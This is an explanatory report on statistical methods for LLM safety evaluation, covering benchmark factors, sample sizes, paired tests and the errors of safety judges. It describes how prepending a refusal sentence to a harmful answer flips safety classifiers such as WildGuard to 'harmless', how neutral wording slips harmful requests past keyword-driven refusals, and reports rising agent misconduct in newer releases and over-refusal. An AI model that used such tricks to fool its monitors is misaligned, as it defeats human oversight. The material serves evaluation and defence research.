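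The researchers estimated each model's ability on each benchmark, then used factor analysis to look for a few underlying traits that explain why some scores rise and fall together. One factor explained 47% of the variation between models, two explained 69% and three 77%.

| Factor | Benchmarks that define it |
|---|---|
| Refusal strictness | HarmBench, SORRY-Bench and AHB, with OR-Bench-Hard pointing the other way |
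| Truthfulness | TruthfulQA and Do-Not-Answer |
| Contextual harm | AdvBench and Health-ORSC |

Five of the eight benchmarks are supposed to test whether models refuse harmful requests, but two of the five, AdvBench and Do-Not-Answer, belong with other factors. An evaluator who replaced AdvBench with HarmBench could keep calling the score "harm refusal" while measuring something different. SORRY-Bench would be a better substitute for HarmBench, since models' abilities on the two correlate at 0.89.

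OR-Bench-Hard penalises over-refusal, and models that do well on HarmBench tend to do badly on it. Averaging the two therefore cancels out some of the information. When researchers averaged HarmBench, SORRY-Bench and OR-Bench-Hard as published, a test of 25 well-chosen items reproduced the models' ranking with a correlation of 0.79. After they reversed the OR-Bench-Hard scores, the correlation rose to 0.96.

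The third factor is less certain than the other two. Some of the statistical criteria indicated only two factors, and Fonseca Rivera and colleagues consider it well established only that there are at least two. AdvBench and Health-ORSC are the only two of the eight graded by phrase matching, so what they share may partly be that grading method.

The fitted model also makes much shorter tests possible. An item gives the most information when the model has about an even chance of passing it:

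information = a² × P × (1 − P)

An adaptive test estimates the model's ability, selects the most informative item at that level, updates the estimate and repeats. On HarmBench, SORRY-Bench and OR-Bench-Hard, about ten items chosen this way estimated scores with 18–34% less error than ten random items, and the resulting rankings correlated at 0.92 to 0.94 with those from the full benchmarks. This cuts the cost of running those benchmarks by 97–99%. The advantage over random selection shrinks as tests get longer, and at 50 items random selection did as well or better on five of the eight benchmarks.

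Short tests are less suited to close comparisons between releases. A fixed 25-item truthfulness test, for example, estimated TruthfulQA scores with a typical error of about 5 percentage points. The researchers checked their methods on models held out of the fitting, but chose those models at random rather than by date. They acknowledge that the same items may not stay informative for future models.

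### Checking that the old release is still the old release

An overlap test fails if the provider has changed the old model without telling evaluators. Evaluators usually reach hosted models through an API, a connection that lets their software send requests, and they can't see which weights produce the answers. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues found that a 40-item ability test could tell apart 99.5% of the 8,911 possible pairs among 134 models. The other 41 pairs had similar abilities but still disagreed on a median of 1,052 items. Comparing answers item by item can therefore expose a swap that leaves the score unchanged. In a trial on 16 API connections with 500 items each, this method identified 13 of the 14 distinct models. It also did not separate two catalogue entries that appeared to be the same model under different names.

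One connection disagreed with its own answers from two months earlier on 33.6% of TruthfulQA items. The researchers expected only 2.0% from ordinary variation and concluded that the model's behaviour had changed. But when they collected answers again, the median connection disagreed with itself on 25% of TruthfulQA items, so the strength of this evidence depends on which baseline is right. On Do-Not-Answer, where the judge was steadier, the median was 2.8%. An evaluator should therefore measure ordinary variation on the same items, with the same judge, before accusing a provider of swapping the model.

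### Whether an item measures the same thing in newer models

Linking two tests through anchors assumes that an anchor measures the same thing in old and new models. Psychometricians check such assumptions by looking for differential item functioning (DIF), which occurs when two groups of equal ability pass an item at different rates. Two groups can differ in overall safety without DIF. On HarmBench, closed models averaged 0.776 and open ones 0.507, but Stewart and colleagues found no items with DIF after matching the models on ability.

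Thirteen of the 398 HarmBench items did give different results for 21 OpenAI models and 11 Anthropic models after matching on a single overall ability. Matching models separately on direct requests, requests set in a longer scenario and requests for copyrighted text reduced that number to one. Three abilities also predicted models' answers better than one. Copyright items stood out most, probably because reproducing a protected text depends mainly on whether the model memorised it.

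Most of the 13 flags may therefore have come from combining different behaviours into one score. Stewart and colleagues don't rule out real differences between developers, because the groups are small and the narrower ability estimates are calculated from the same items they are meant to check.

The study grouped models by developer, so it doesn't show whether items measure the same thing in old and new models. One reason to doubt that they do is that developers may train new models against a well-known jailbreak, and an item that uses it may then measure whether the model has seen that jailbreak before. Evaluators could check for this by grouping models by release date. If old models passed an anchor 50% of the time and new models of equal ability passed it 85% of the time, the evaluator should drop it.

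This check misses changes that affect all items about equally, because the evaluator estimates ability from the test itself. If newer models recognise the test and behave more cautiously throughout, every item becomes easier for them by a similar amount. Their estimated ability rises, so the evaluator matches them with models that have the same higher estimate, and no single item looks unusual. Detecting this shift requires evidence from outside the test, such as measurements on live traffic.

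## How many prompts a comparison needs

Even when two scores are comparable, the gap between them may be due to chance. The number of prompts needed to rule that out depends on what the evaluator wants to know. A test can be too small to show whether release B is safer than release A, but large enough to show whether one release's harm rate (the share of harmful requests it helps with) is below some limit.

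Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, did the calculations for both questions on fixed lists of prompts. Published estimates of harm rates for leading models are sparse, so Kaur chose a few plausible, illustrative rates and applied the same ones to every test.

### Detecting a difference

Suppose release A gives harmful answers to 1% of requests and release B to 0.5%. Halving the harm rate is a real improvement. But on the 520 prompts of AdvBench we would expect about five harmful answers from A and two or three from B, and chance could easily erase or reverse a gap that small.

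The power of a test is the probability that it detects a difference of a given size when the difference exists. Researchers usually aim for 80%. If each release answers its own sample of prompts, the number needed per release is

n = (z_α + z_β)² × [p_A(1 − p_A) + p_B(1 − p_B)] / (p_A − p_B)²

Here p_A and p_B are the two harm rates. Setting z_α to 1.645 gives a 5% chance of announcing an improvement when there is none, and setting z_β to 0.842 gives 80% power. For a fall from 1% to 0.5%, the formula gives 6.183 × 0.014875 / 0.000025, or about 3,679 prompts per release, for a one-sided test, which can detect only an improvement. A two-sided test, which can also detect that B is worse, needs 4,670 per release.

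Common safety tests are much shorter. Kaur estimates a power of 22.6% for AdvBench and 18.7% for HarmBench, which has 400 prompts. A developer who runs AdvBench on two releases and finds no significant difference has learned little, because the test would miss a halving of the harm rate more than three times out of four. The longest of the eight tests in the study, with 2,100 items, has a power of 59.3%. These figures depend only on each test's length and the assumed rates, so they don't rank the tests by quality.

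Larger gaps take far fewer prompts to detect. By the same formula, detecting a fall from 8% to 4% takes about 430 prompts per release. A gap of 1.67 percentage points, like the one between Fable 5.1 and Opus 5, would take about 2,100 if both failure rates were near 5%.

An evaluator can also use the formula to calculate and report the smallest difference that the test could reliably detect. *Mind the GAP* (2026), a study of AI agents, reports that with about 252 trials per model and condition, it could detect differences of at least 10 to 13 points. It would therefore probably have missed most of the changes that developers report between releases.

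### Running the same prompts on both releases

If both releases answer the same prompts, the evaluator can compare them prompt by prompt. Here is an invented result for 500 prompts:

| | B's answer safe | B's answer harmful |
|---|---|---|
| **A's answer safe** | 468 | 2 |
| **A's answer harmful** | 14 | 16 |

Release A gave harmful answers to 30 of the 500 prompts (6.0%) and release B to 18 (3.6%). The outcome was the same on 484 prompts, so those can't show which release is safer. McNemar's test uses only the other 16, and B did better on 14 of them. If the releases were equally safe, each of the 16 would be as likely to favor A as B, like a coin toss, and the chance of 14 or more favoring B would be 137/65,536, or 0.2%. Treating the two sets of answers as separate samples would have put the chance of such a gap at about 4%.

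The two percentages alone don't determine the result. Suppose B had fixed 22 of A's failures and introduced 10 new ones. The scores would still be 6.0% and 3.6%, but the chance of a split at least that lopsided would be 2.5%, twelve times as high.

In *When LLMs get significantly worse*, Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026) recommend this one-sided version of McNemar's test for checking whether a compressed model has lost accuracy. They calculate that ignoring the pairing overstates the uncertainty by a factor of about 2.2 in a typical case, where accuracy is near 50% and 10% of the outcomes change. With roughly 20,000 questions, they detected a drop of 0.3 percentage points.

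Their experiments also show why an evaluator shouldn't conclude much from a single changed answer. When they ran the same model twice with the same command and no deliberate randomness, tiny rounding errors changed 1.3% of the outcomes. Harmless changes of hardware or software raised that to as much as 2.8%. Even a large number of changes may not mean that a model is worse. In one compressed model, 8.7% of outcomes changed with no loss of accuracy. In another, 9.0% changed and accuracy fell by 0.79 points, because more outcomes went from right to wrong than from wrong to right.

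Pairing helps less when harm is rare, because few prompts change from one result to the other. In the best case for the fall from 1% to 0.5%, B fixes half of A's failures and introduces no new ones. At least five prompts must change to pass the 5% threshold, even if every change is an improvement. If A and B were equally safe, five changes would all be improvements with probability 1/32, or about 3%. But B fixes only one prompt in 200, so AdvBench would yield two or three changes on average. An 80% chance of at least five changes requires about 1,350 prompts. If A's and B's failures are unrelated, pairing doesn't reduce the number of prompts needed, which is again about 3,700.

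Zhou, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Single Canonical Prompts Underestimate LLM Safety's Surface-Form Sensitivity*, faced the same limit when they compared wordings instead of releases. They sent 370 harmful requests to five models in the original English and in four rewritten forms. The clearest increase in harm came from GPT-4o-mini with Chinese translations, where 24 requests went from a safe answer to an unsafe one and only 2 went the other way. But the median comparison had 26 changed outcomes, so the test had 80% power only if at least about 78% of the changes went in one direction. Fourteen of the 20 comparisons weren't significant, but there could still be real differences in many of those.

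Kübler and colleagues suggest dropping prompts whose results are unlikely to change, since unchanged prompts add no evidence about the difference. They ran one model ten times with some randomness on a 12,032-question exam and removed the questions whose outcome never varied. That cut the exam almost in half while keeping 86% to 89% of the changes that two compressed versions of the model produced. But a new release differs from its predecessor much more than a compressed copy differs from its original, and Sheng and Lu found no dependable way to predict which answers an update would make worse. A shortened test also can't give the overall harm rate, because it leaves out the easy prompts.

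Small paired tests can reveal large regressions. *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (2025) compared old and new models from nine product families on the same 40 scenarios. The misconduct rate rose 22.8 points for Grok and 14.9 points for GPT, and both 95% confidence intervals excluded zero. For GLM, Minimax-M and Gemini Pro, 40 scenarios were too few to establish that the rate had changed.

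### What a clean result establishes

Suppose a single release answers 520 prompts and the judge finds none of the answers harmful. The release's true harm rate may still be above zero, and we can calculate how high it could plausibly be.

If the true rate is p and the prompts are independent, the chance that all n answers are safe is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the rate at which a clean result would have only a 5% chance:

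(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

If a release gives no harmful answers to 520 prompts, the 95% upper bound on its true rate of harmful answers is 0.57%, or about one in 174. A release with a higher rate would have less than a 5% chance of that result. For n prompts, the bound is approximately 3/n. Lower rates remain plausible. A release with a true rate of 0.1% has a 59.4% chance of giving no harmful answers to the 520 prompts, but would give about 1,000 in response to a million such requests.

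Kaur calculated the chance of a clean result for several combinations:

| True harm rate | 250 prompts | 520 prompts | 2,100 prompts | 10,000 prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 8.1% | 0.5% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |
| 0.1% | 77.9% | 59.4% | 12.2% | under 0.1% |
| 0.01% | 97.5% | 94.9% | 81.1% | 36.8% |

The top row shows that if the true harm rate is 1%, 299 prompts are enough to keep the chance of finding no harmful responses below 5%. Seven of the eight tests in the study are at least that long. AdvBench is therefore long enough to show that a release's harm rate is probably below 1%, but too short to show that a release has cut the rate from 1% to 0.5%.

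A clean result, with no harmful answers, can also be strong evidence for a lower rate. Suppose an evaluator starts with even odds that a release's harm rate is 1% or 0.5%. The chance of a clean result on 520 prompts is 0.54% at the higher rate and 7.4% at the lower one, so the odds become about 14 to 1 in favour of the lower rate. With one harmful answer, the odds would still be about 7 to 1, because about five harmful answers would be expected at a 1% rate.

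For rarer harms, the same clean run provides much less evidence. If the harm rate is either 0.1% or 0.05%, and both are equally likely at the start, a clean run moves the odds to only about 1.3 to 1 in favour of the lower rate. A single harmful answer in the run moves them to about 1.5 to 1 in favour of the higher rate. Kaur assumes that an evaluator could feasibly run at most 100,000 prompts. When the higher rate is below about 0.0014%, or one in 70,000, even a clean run of that length can't double the odds that the rate is half as high. Kaur argues that developers should stop enlarging prompt lists for such harms and support their safety claims with other evidence. An attack campaign that works on unsafe models and fails on safe ones can provide more evidence per trial than a fixed list.

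The bound applies only to requests like those in the test. Kaur compared AdvBench and HarmBench with 9,089 real messages to chatbots and found that the test prompts resembled one another about three times as closely as they resembled the real messages. The real messages come mostly from ordinary users, so the comparison doesn't show how well the tests represent real attacks. The bound also covers only the harm the judge detects. If the judge misses half the harmful answers, the true rate could be twice the bound.

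### When prompts are not independent

The formulas so far count each prompt as a separate test. Ten paraphrases of one request for a phishing email come closer to one test than to ten, because a model that refuses the first will probably refuse the others. The design effect, a correction from survey research, measures how much this matters:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

effective sample size = n / design effect

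Here m is the average size of a group of related prompts, and ρ (rho) is the correlation between outcomes within a group. Every prompt counts in full if ρ is 0, while each group counts as a single prompt if ρ is 1. With groups of ten and a correlation of only 0.1, the design effect is 1.9, so 520 prompts provide about as much information as 274 independent ones. The upper bound after a clean result roughly doubles, to 1.1%. That figure is only a rough guide, and Kaur recommends a statistical model that includes the correlation directly.

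*Intent Laundering* (Golchin and Wetter, 2026) scored the similarity of every pair of prompts in AdvBench and found that more than 45% of prompts were near-identical to another. At a looser threshold, only about 11% were unique, compared with nearly 94% in an equally large sample of school maths problems. Other lists have less duplication. *FUSE* (2026), a framework for testing dangerous capabilities, counts its 200 harm queries as 162 after removing redundancy, so margins of error based on 200 are too narrow by a factor of 1.11.

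Similar text doesn't guarantee similar outcomes, so evaluators should estimate ρ from the results. *DiagnosticIQ* (2026), a test of advice on industrial maintenance, has about 45 questions for each underlying rule, and ρ within a rule averaged 0.896. The design effect was about 40, which reduced thousands of questions to the equivalent of about 130 independent ones. Accounting for this widened the margin of error from ±1.2 to ±7.5 points, and the top three models were no longer distinguishable.

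That was a capability test, but a model's answers to rewordings of the same harmful request are correlated too. In the experiment by Zhou and colleagues, between 12% and 28% of requests got an unsafe answer in at least one of the five forms, depending on the model. If the five outcomes had been independent, the range would have been 26% to 58%. An evaluator who turns 100 requests into 500 by rewording them will learn more about how wording affects the model, but won't have 500 independent tests of its harm rate.

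Repeated answers to one prompt are another kind of group. *V³AST-Bench* (Feng, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) ran coding agents four times on each task. For Claude Opus 4.8, the published counts cover 769 combinations of a task and an agent program. In 574, none of the four runs caused harm, and in 103, all four did. These counts imply a correlation of about 0.79 between runs and a design effect of about 3.4, so four runs of a task gave little more information than one.

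Reports should therefore make clear whether they count prompts or answers. Kaur's example is Anthropic's model card for Claude 2, which reported harmful responses on 4 of 328 prompts. That puts the rate per prompt between 0.33% and 3.09%. But Anthropic had sampled five answers to each prompt and didn't publish how many of the 1,640 answers were harmful. Readers therefore can't work out the rate per answer, which is closer to what users experience.

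Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, shows how much repetition can help. If n independent prompts each get K answers, the variance of the average score is

variance = (V_between + V_within / K) / n

V_between is the variation in how hard the prompts are, and V_within is the average variation between answers to the same prompt. More answers per prompt shrink only the V_within term, while more prompts shrink both. In Miller's example, where difficulty is spread evenly, using four answers per prompt instead of one halves the variance, but no number of answers can cut it by more than two-thirds.

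*Phantom Gains* (2026), a study of models trained on their own output, found an apparent 10-point fall in refusal rate during training when it used only ten prompts. The fall matched earlier reports that such training weakens safety, but the evidence for it disappeared when the researchers used 50 prompts and sampled each four times. The larger test still couldn't rule out a 10-point fall, because the smallest change it could reliably detect was about 11 points. Settling the question would take several times as many prompts.

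## Grading answers by meaning rather than by keywords

The sample-size calculations so far assume that every verdict is correct, but a judge may respond to particular words in an answer rather than to its meaning.

The simplest judge, string matching, searches each answer for refusal phrases such as "I'm sorry" and "I cannot", and counts every answer without one as a successful attack. It is free to run and always gives the same verdict on the same text, so *Jailbreak susceptibility prediction and mitigation via the behavioral geometry of models* (2026) uses a 30-phrase list as its main measure on about 215,000 answers, with a language-model judge as a check. *What Counts as Attack Success?* (Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 76 papers that attack language models to test them and found that 14 used string matching.

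### Two errors of a phrase list

A list of common refusal phrases can miss a refusal that uses other words. *A Blind Spot in Alignment* (2026) compared a list of 31 phrases with human verdicts on 200 answers from 32 models. People found 94 refusals. The list missed 41 of them, mostly because the models had declined indirectly, and wrongly marked only about four other answers as refusals. The refusal rate was therefore 28.5% according to the list, compared with 47% according to the human verdicts.

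Keyword matching can also count a harmful answer as a refusal because the answer contains a listed phrase. The 37 phrases that Wan and colleagues tested include "never" and "is not", which could appear in any set of instructions. Of 48 answers that a human annotator labelled harmful, seven contained a listed phrase and so counted as refusals. Which error is more common depends on the list and the models. In *Defensive Refusal Bias* (2026), a study of requests from people who defend computer systems, pattern matching counted more refusals than human raters did.

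Even punctuation can ruin the count. Paramkusham (2026), in *Trustworthiness Costs of Domain Adaptation in Small Language Models*, sent small models 200 harmful requests from HarmBench, without a jailbreak and with one attempt each, and searched the start of each answer for 24 refusal phrases. Some of the models had a "safety adapter", a small set of extra weights trained on answers that people had preferred. These models often wrote "I can't" with a curly apostrophe, but the phrase list had a straight one. Paramkusham later rescored the same answers with the apostrophes made uniform:

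| | ASR of the original model | ASR with the adapter, first scoring | ASR with the adapter, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 8.5% | 98.5% | 10.5% |
| Gemma-2 2B | 1.5% | 99.5% | 24.5% |

Under the first scoring, the adapter appeared to have destroyed both models' safety. After the correction, Llama is almost unchanged, while Gemma still refuses much less often than it did without the adapter. The same scoring flaw had led Paramkusham to report in an earlier version of the paper that training on legal texts made Llama's safety collapse. Correcting it lowered the attack success rates of the three training runs behind that claim from 84.0%, 49.0% and 77.5% to 10.5%, 12.0% and 8.0%. Paramkusham could correct the figures because the answers had been saved. The corrected figures still measure how often the models failed to refuse rather than how often they gave harmful help.

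If a developer trains a new release on text with different punctuation, an evaluator who compares it with earlier releases using an unchanged test script could easily measure a collapse in safety that didn't happen.

### Learned judges can rely on wording too

Trained classifiers usually recognise refusals better than phrase lists do. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026), a classifier called WildGuard agreed with the human consensus on 96.3% of answers to XSTest prompts, against 90.0% for string matching. But WildGuard also judges whether an answer is harmful, and a refusal phrase in the answer can make that judgement wrong.

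Feng, Zang and colleagues (2026), in *When Refusal Looks Safe*, found a likely cause in WildGuard's training data. The data contain 10,651 refusals of harmful requests, all labelled harmless, so a classifier can learn that refusal wording means a harmless answer. To test this, the researchers added a sentence such as "I apologize, but I cannot fulfill your request" to answers labelled harmful, without changing the harmful content.

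Researchers tested nine safety classifiers by adding each of three refusal sentences to harmful answers. With the refusal at the start of the answer, about 5% to 38% of the harmful answers in one test set, depending on the classifier, flipped from "harmful" to "harmless" under at least one of the three sentences. WildGuard was the worst affected, and the flips reduced the share of harmful answers it recognised from 67% to about 30%. Unrelated sentences, such as "The capital of France is Paris", flipped fewer than 1% of its verdicts. On a second test set, with the refusal at the end of the answer, 59% flipped.

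WildGuard responded to the meaning of a refusal, not just to its keywords, but gave the refusal too much weight against the rest of the answer. Adding "I cannot." flipped 4.6% of its verdicts, the full sentence "I cannot fulfill your request." flipped 21.4%, and the fragment "fulfill your request" flipped none. Real models also produce answers that combine a refusal with other content, as Fable 5.1 did when asked for an injection dose.

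Two classifiers trained on more varied safe answers, including ones that explain a danger or suggest an alternative, were barely more sensitive to refusals than to unrelated sentences. This fits the training-data explanation, though the classifiers also differ in other ways. Feng and colleagues partly fixed the error in seven of the classifiers by switching off a small set of internal components associated with it. The average flip rate on the first test set fell from 16.4% to 3.4%.

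The order of the content can matter as well. Fandina, Choshen and colleagues (2024), in *How Safe is Your Safety Metric?*, joined exchanges that a judge had already scored one by one. When they combined four exchanges that GPT-3.5 had scored as unsafe, GPT-3.5 called the combination safe in 203 of 1,000 cases. GPT-4o did so in only two, but it was very sensitive to order. With 16 exchanges of mixed safety, it rated about 80% of the combinations safe when the safest exchanges came first and 1% when the most harmful came first. Both models are old, so the figures are weak evidence about current judges. The test is easy to repeat, though, and worth repeating for any judge that grades long conversations.

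A judge's verdicts also depend on the wording of its instructions. In *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?*, Zhang (2026) had Claude Sonnet 4.6 grade six models' answers to 400 HarmBench requests under 12 versions of the instructions, all with the same definition of harm. The share of DeepSeek V3's answers judged harmful ranged from 13.3% to 37.5% across the versions.

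The two versions at those extremes differ in structure and framing as well as wording. One casts the judge as an expert and tells it to assess each claim separately, while the other does neither. Even among versions with the same structure and framing, rewording moved DeepSeek's rate by up to 20.1 percentage points. GPT-4.1's rate moved by only 2.1 points across all 12, so the effect doesn't cancel out when an evaluator compares two models. DeepSeek had the highest rate under every version, but whether GLM-5 looked safer than Claude Sonnet 4.6 depended on the version.

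Most of the variation came from copyright requests, where the rate varied by 39.6 points. These requests are a quarter of the list, so they alone can move the overall rate by about 10 points. The instructions define harm as specific, actionable information, which is hard to apply to a paraphrase of a protected text. All 12 versions agreed on harassment. Zhang had no human labels, so can't say which version is most accurate.

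### The "Coin Flip" audit

*A Coin Flip for Safety*, a paper at ICML 2026, checked judges against human verdicts on answers produced by attacks. The researchers used 100 HarmBench requests, four open models and five kinds of attack, ranging from sending the request unchanged to Best-of-N, which tries up to 10,000 random variations of it. People rated 6,642 answers on a scale from 1 (a clear refusal) to 5 (full compliance), and answers rated 3 or higher counted as harmful.

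Most attack attempts end in an obvious refusal, and paying people to label those would have used up the budget. The researchers therefore labelled only answers that an automated judge called StrongREJECT had already marked as harmful. People agreed that 1,437 of these, or 22%, were harmful.

The audit's finding that judges barely beat chance comes from four other judges. The researchers tested these on a subset with equal numbers of harmful and harmless answers, where guessing would be right half the time. Three kinds of change affected the judges' accuracy:

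- **The attack.** Attacks can produce distorted text unlike the answers on which developers trained and checked the judges.
- **The model.** On answers to unmodified requests, the HarmBench classifier was right 45% of the time for Llama-3.1-8B and 58% for a Gemma model with 27 billion parameters.
- **The subject.** Some requests were much harder to judge than others. Keeping only the 41 that the judges handled best raised average accuracy to 70%.

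These changes also interact. Llama's answers to unmodified requests were among the hardest to grade, but Gemma's were considerably easier, so an evaluator can't measure one correction for each attack and apply it to every model.

Making a judge stricter or more lenient didn't solve the problem. A judge called JailJudge scores each answer, but for Llama's answers, the chance that it scored a random harmful answer above a random harmless one was between 48% and 64%, depending on the attack. When the scores barely separate harmful answers from harmless ones, no cutoff can separate them well.

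The "coin flip" result applies to difficult cases, because the audit left out everything that StrongREJECT had marked as safe. Wan and colleagues tested the same HarmBench classifier on all 1,040 answers from another experiment, including the easy refusals. It agreed with the human annotator on 97% of the answers but missed 21 of the 48 harmful ones. Agreement was high because most answers were harmless and easy to recognise, so accuracy alone doesn't show how far a judge distorts a safety score.

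### How judge errors change a score

An evaluator needs two rates to work out the distortion. The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of harmful answers that the judge marks as harmful. The false positive rate (FPR) is the share of safe answers that it marks as harmful. In the experiment by Wan and colleagues, the HarmBench classifier had a TPR of 27/48, or 56%, and an FPR of 6/992, or 0.6%.

The score is the share of all answers that the judge marks as harmful, and these come from two groups. Harmful answers make up a share of the total equal to the true rate, and the judge marks a fraction TPR of them. Safe answers make up the rest, and the judge marks a fraction FPR of those. Adding the two gives

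expected score = TPR × true rate + FPR × (1 − true rate)

For the HarmBench classifier, this is 0.56 × 4.6% + 0.006 × 95.4%, or about 3.2%, where the human annotator found 4.6%.

Chouldechova and colleagues use this formula to show how a judge can make two equally safe systems look different. Both systems give harmful answers half the time, and the judge is right about 80% of each system's answers. The first system nevertheless scores 46% and the second 60%. The TPR and FPR follow from those figures. With equal numbers of harmful and safe answers, an accuracy of 0.8 means that TPR − FPR = 0.6. The scores mean that TPR + FPR is 0.92 for the first system and 1.20 for the second. For 1,000 answers from each:

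| | First system | Second system |
|---|---|---|
| TPR | 0.76 | 0.90 |
| FPR | 0.16 | 0.30 |
| Harmful answers marked harmful (of 500) | 380 | 450 |
| Safe answers marked harmful (of 500) | 80 | 150 |
| Correct verdicts | 800 | 800 |
| Score | 46% | 60% |

The judge makes 200 mistakes on each system, but more of them are false alarms on the second. With 500 requests per system, the resulting false gap would already exceed four standard errors.

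Wan and colleagues gave eight judges the same answers from two Llama models under one attack. The human annotator found attack success rates of 4.2% for Llama 2 and 5.0% for Llama 3, too close to separate. The HarmBench classifier made Llama 3 look safer, at 1.9% against 4.4% for Llama 2, while OpenAI's moderation tool made it look more dangerous, at 7.7% against 3.5%. The classifier had missed 14 of Llama 3's harmful answers to requests for misinformation. The moderation tool, which receives only the answer, had flagged many of Llama 3's refusals, mostly ones about bombs and other weapons.

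The comparison is safer if the judge has the same TPR and FPR for both releases. The measured difference is then the true difference multiplied by TPR − FPR, so it shrinks but keeps its direction as long as the judge is better than chance. False alarms can still hide progress when harm is rare. With a TPR of 90% and an FPR of 2%, a release with a true harm rate of 1% scores 2.9%, and one with a true rate of 0.5% scores 2.4%. Halving the harm therefore lowers the score by only about 15%.

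### Checking and correcting a judge

An evaluator who knows the judge's TPR and FPR can solve the formula for the true rate. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) gives the result, which statisticians call the Rogan–Gladen estimator:

true rate = (score − FPR) / (TPR − FPR)

In the example with two systems, this gives (0.46 − 0.16) / 0.6 and (0.60 − 0.30) / 0.6, which are both 0.5.

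The evaluator has to estimate the TPR and FPR from a sample of answers that people have labelled, which adds uncertainty. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025) calculate this uncertainty in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*. In the terms used here, one of their examples has a judge with a TPR of 90% and an FPR of 30% that marks 30% of answers as harmful. The corrected rate is zero, because false alarms alone would produce that score. Even with unlimited test answers, getting a confidence interval narrower than 10 percentage points takes about 200 labelled answers. An interval of that width is far too imprecise to settle a gap of one or two points between releases. A better judge needs fewer labels, because the uncertainty is proportional to 1 / (TPR − FPR).

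The judge's true positive rate (TPR) is hard to estimate when harmful answers are rare. If 1% of a release's answers are harmful, a random sample of 100 will contain about one, which is far too few to estimate how many the judge misses. The evaluator can find more harmful answers by labelling those the judge flagged, but must also label some that it passed to find the ones it missed.

Lee and colleagues show that labels for one model's answers can be reused for the next model if the judge's errors depend only on whether an answer is actually good or bad, not on which model wrote it. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found a case where that assumption fails. Two judges graded two models' answers to biology questions from MMLU-Pro. For one judge, the equivalent of TPR − FPR was 0.09 on one model's answers and 0.38 on the other's. Using one model's labels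 to correct both biology scores gave a confident result in the wrong direction. The study measured correctness rather than safety, but the same arithmetic applies.

Evaluators therefore need labels for each model. Chouldechova and colleagues recommend reporting a judge's performance separately for each system and each attack. They cite a report that two judges often mistook Claude 2.1's distinctive way of answering safely for harm, but rarely made that mistake with other models. With 100 labels for each combination of system and attack, comparing two releases under five attacks takes 1,000 labels.

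Fiedler also tested a method that works better with weak judges. It starts from the rate in a human-labelled sample of the model's answers and adjusts it according to how the judge's verdicts on the full test differ from its verdicts on the sample. A poor judge adds little information, but the estimate is still based on the human labels. In simulations where the judge was better on one model than on the other, this method stayed fairly accurate. When the difference was large, the Rogan–Gladen correction with shared labels did worse than no correction.

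*A Coin Flip for Safety* uses a simpler correction: it multiplies the ASR by the judge's precision, the share of flagged answers that are truly harmful. In one comparison, this moved Best-of-N from the highest ASR to the lowest, because its thousands of attempts had produced so many false alarms. The correction doesn't account for harmful answers that the judge missed. Precision also changes with the true rate of harmful answers, so an evaluator can't carry it over to a safer release. A judge with a TPR of 90% and an FPR of 2% has a precision of 83% when 10% of answers are harmful, but only 31% when 1% are.

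Using several judges costs less than human labelling, but the evidence for it is mixed. Six of the eight judges that Wan and colleagues tested put the two Llama models within one point of each other, as the human annotator did, so adding a second or third judge would probably have exposed the two outliers. But in the "Coin Flip" audit, the judges were sometimes wrong even when they agreed almost unanimously, so agreement is weak evidence that judges are right, though disagreement is still a useful warning.

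Even with a fixed judge version, the evaluator has to choose the judge's instructions. Zhang suggests publishing the exact instructions and reporting the range of scores across several wordings. This requires no human labels, but using 12 wordings takes 12 times as much grading as using one.

Human labels have limits too. In *A Blind Spot in Alignment*, the best automated judge agreed with the human consensus about as well as the human annotators agreed with one another. Wan and colleagues found while labelling that an annotator may not know enough to tell whether a claim about an unfamiliar country is false.

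People who grade answers also need a definition of harm, and studies choose different ones. The "Coin Flip" annotators counted an answer as harmful if the model was trying to comply, even if its instructions would fail. Wan and colleagues applied that standard to weapons and hacking, but counted fake news only if it could plausibly cause harm. When one model answered a request for fake news with an absurd story about pirates who demand a victim's underwear, two of the judges in their study flagged it as violent. Wan and colleagues also reviewed 76 papers and found that 23 gave no definition of harm.

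## Whether refusals follow intent or wording

A model that refuses because of alarming words can misread a request, just as a judge that matches stock phrases can misread an answer. Such a model refuses to tell someone how to stop thieves, but helps a thief who avoids alarming words. Testing with most lists of harmful requests can't reveal this problem, because nearly all their prompts express harmful intent in alarming words.

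Golchin and Wetter use the term "triggering cues" for words or phrases with overtly harmful connotations that can set off a refusal whatever the intent. "Steal" is a cue in almost any context, while "without getting caught" is one only next to a harmful request. They found an unusually high number of these cues among the most common words and phrases in AdvBench and HarmBench. They argue that the two benchmarks therefore represent real attacks poorly, since even an unskilled criminal would rarely write "commit identity theft" in a request for help.

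### A four-cell test

Suppose a program refuses every request that contains a form of "steal" or "thief" and answers everything else. Here is an invented test that crosses intent with wording, with 100 requests in each cell:

| | Alarming wording | Neutral wording |
|---|---|---|
| **Harmful intent** | "Help me steal my neighbour's parcels." Refuses 100 | "My neighbour is away. How can I collect his parcels and keep them?" Refuses 0 |
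| **Harmless intent** | "How do I stop thieves taking my parcels?" Refuses 100 | "How do I send my parcels to a locker?" Refuses 0 |

A standard test uses only two of these four cells, harmful requests that sound harmful and ordinary requests that don't. The program gets all 200 of those requests right, but only 200 of the 400 across all four cells, which is no better than chance.

Youden's J, a measure from medical testing, summarises how well refusals separate the two kinds of request:

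J = refusal rate on harmful requests − refusal rate on harmless requests

The program has a J of 100 percentage points on the standard test and zero on the full one. A model that refuses everything also has a J of zero.

Real models usually respond to both intent and wording. Suppose one refuses 98% of the harmful requests with alarming wording, 60% of the harmful ones with neutral wording, 20% of the harmless ones with alarming wording and 2% of the harmless ones with neutral wording. Averaging over wording gives the effect of intent, and averaging over intent gives the effect of wording:

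intent effect = (98 + 60)/2 − (20 + 2)/2 = 68 points

wording effect = (98 + 20)/2 − (60 + 2)/2 = 28 points

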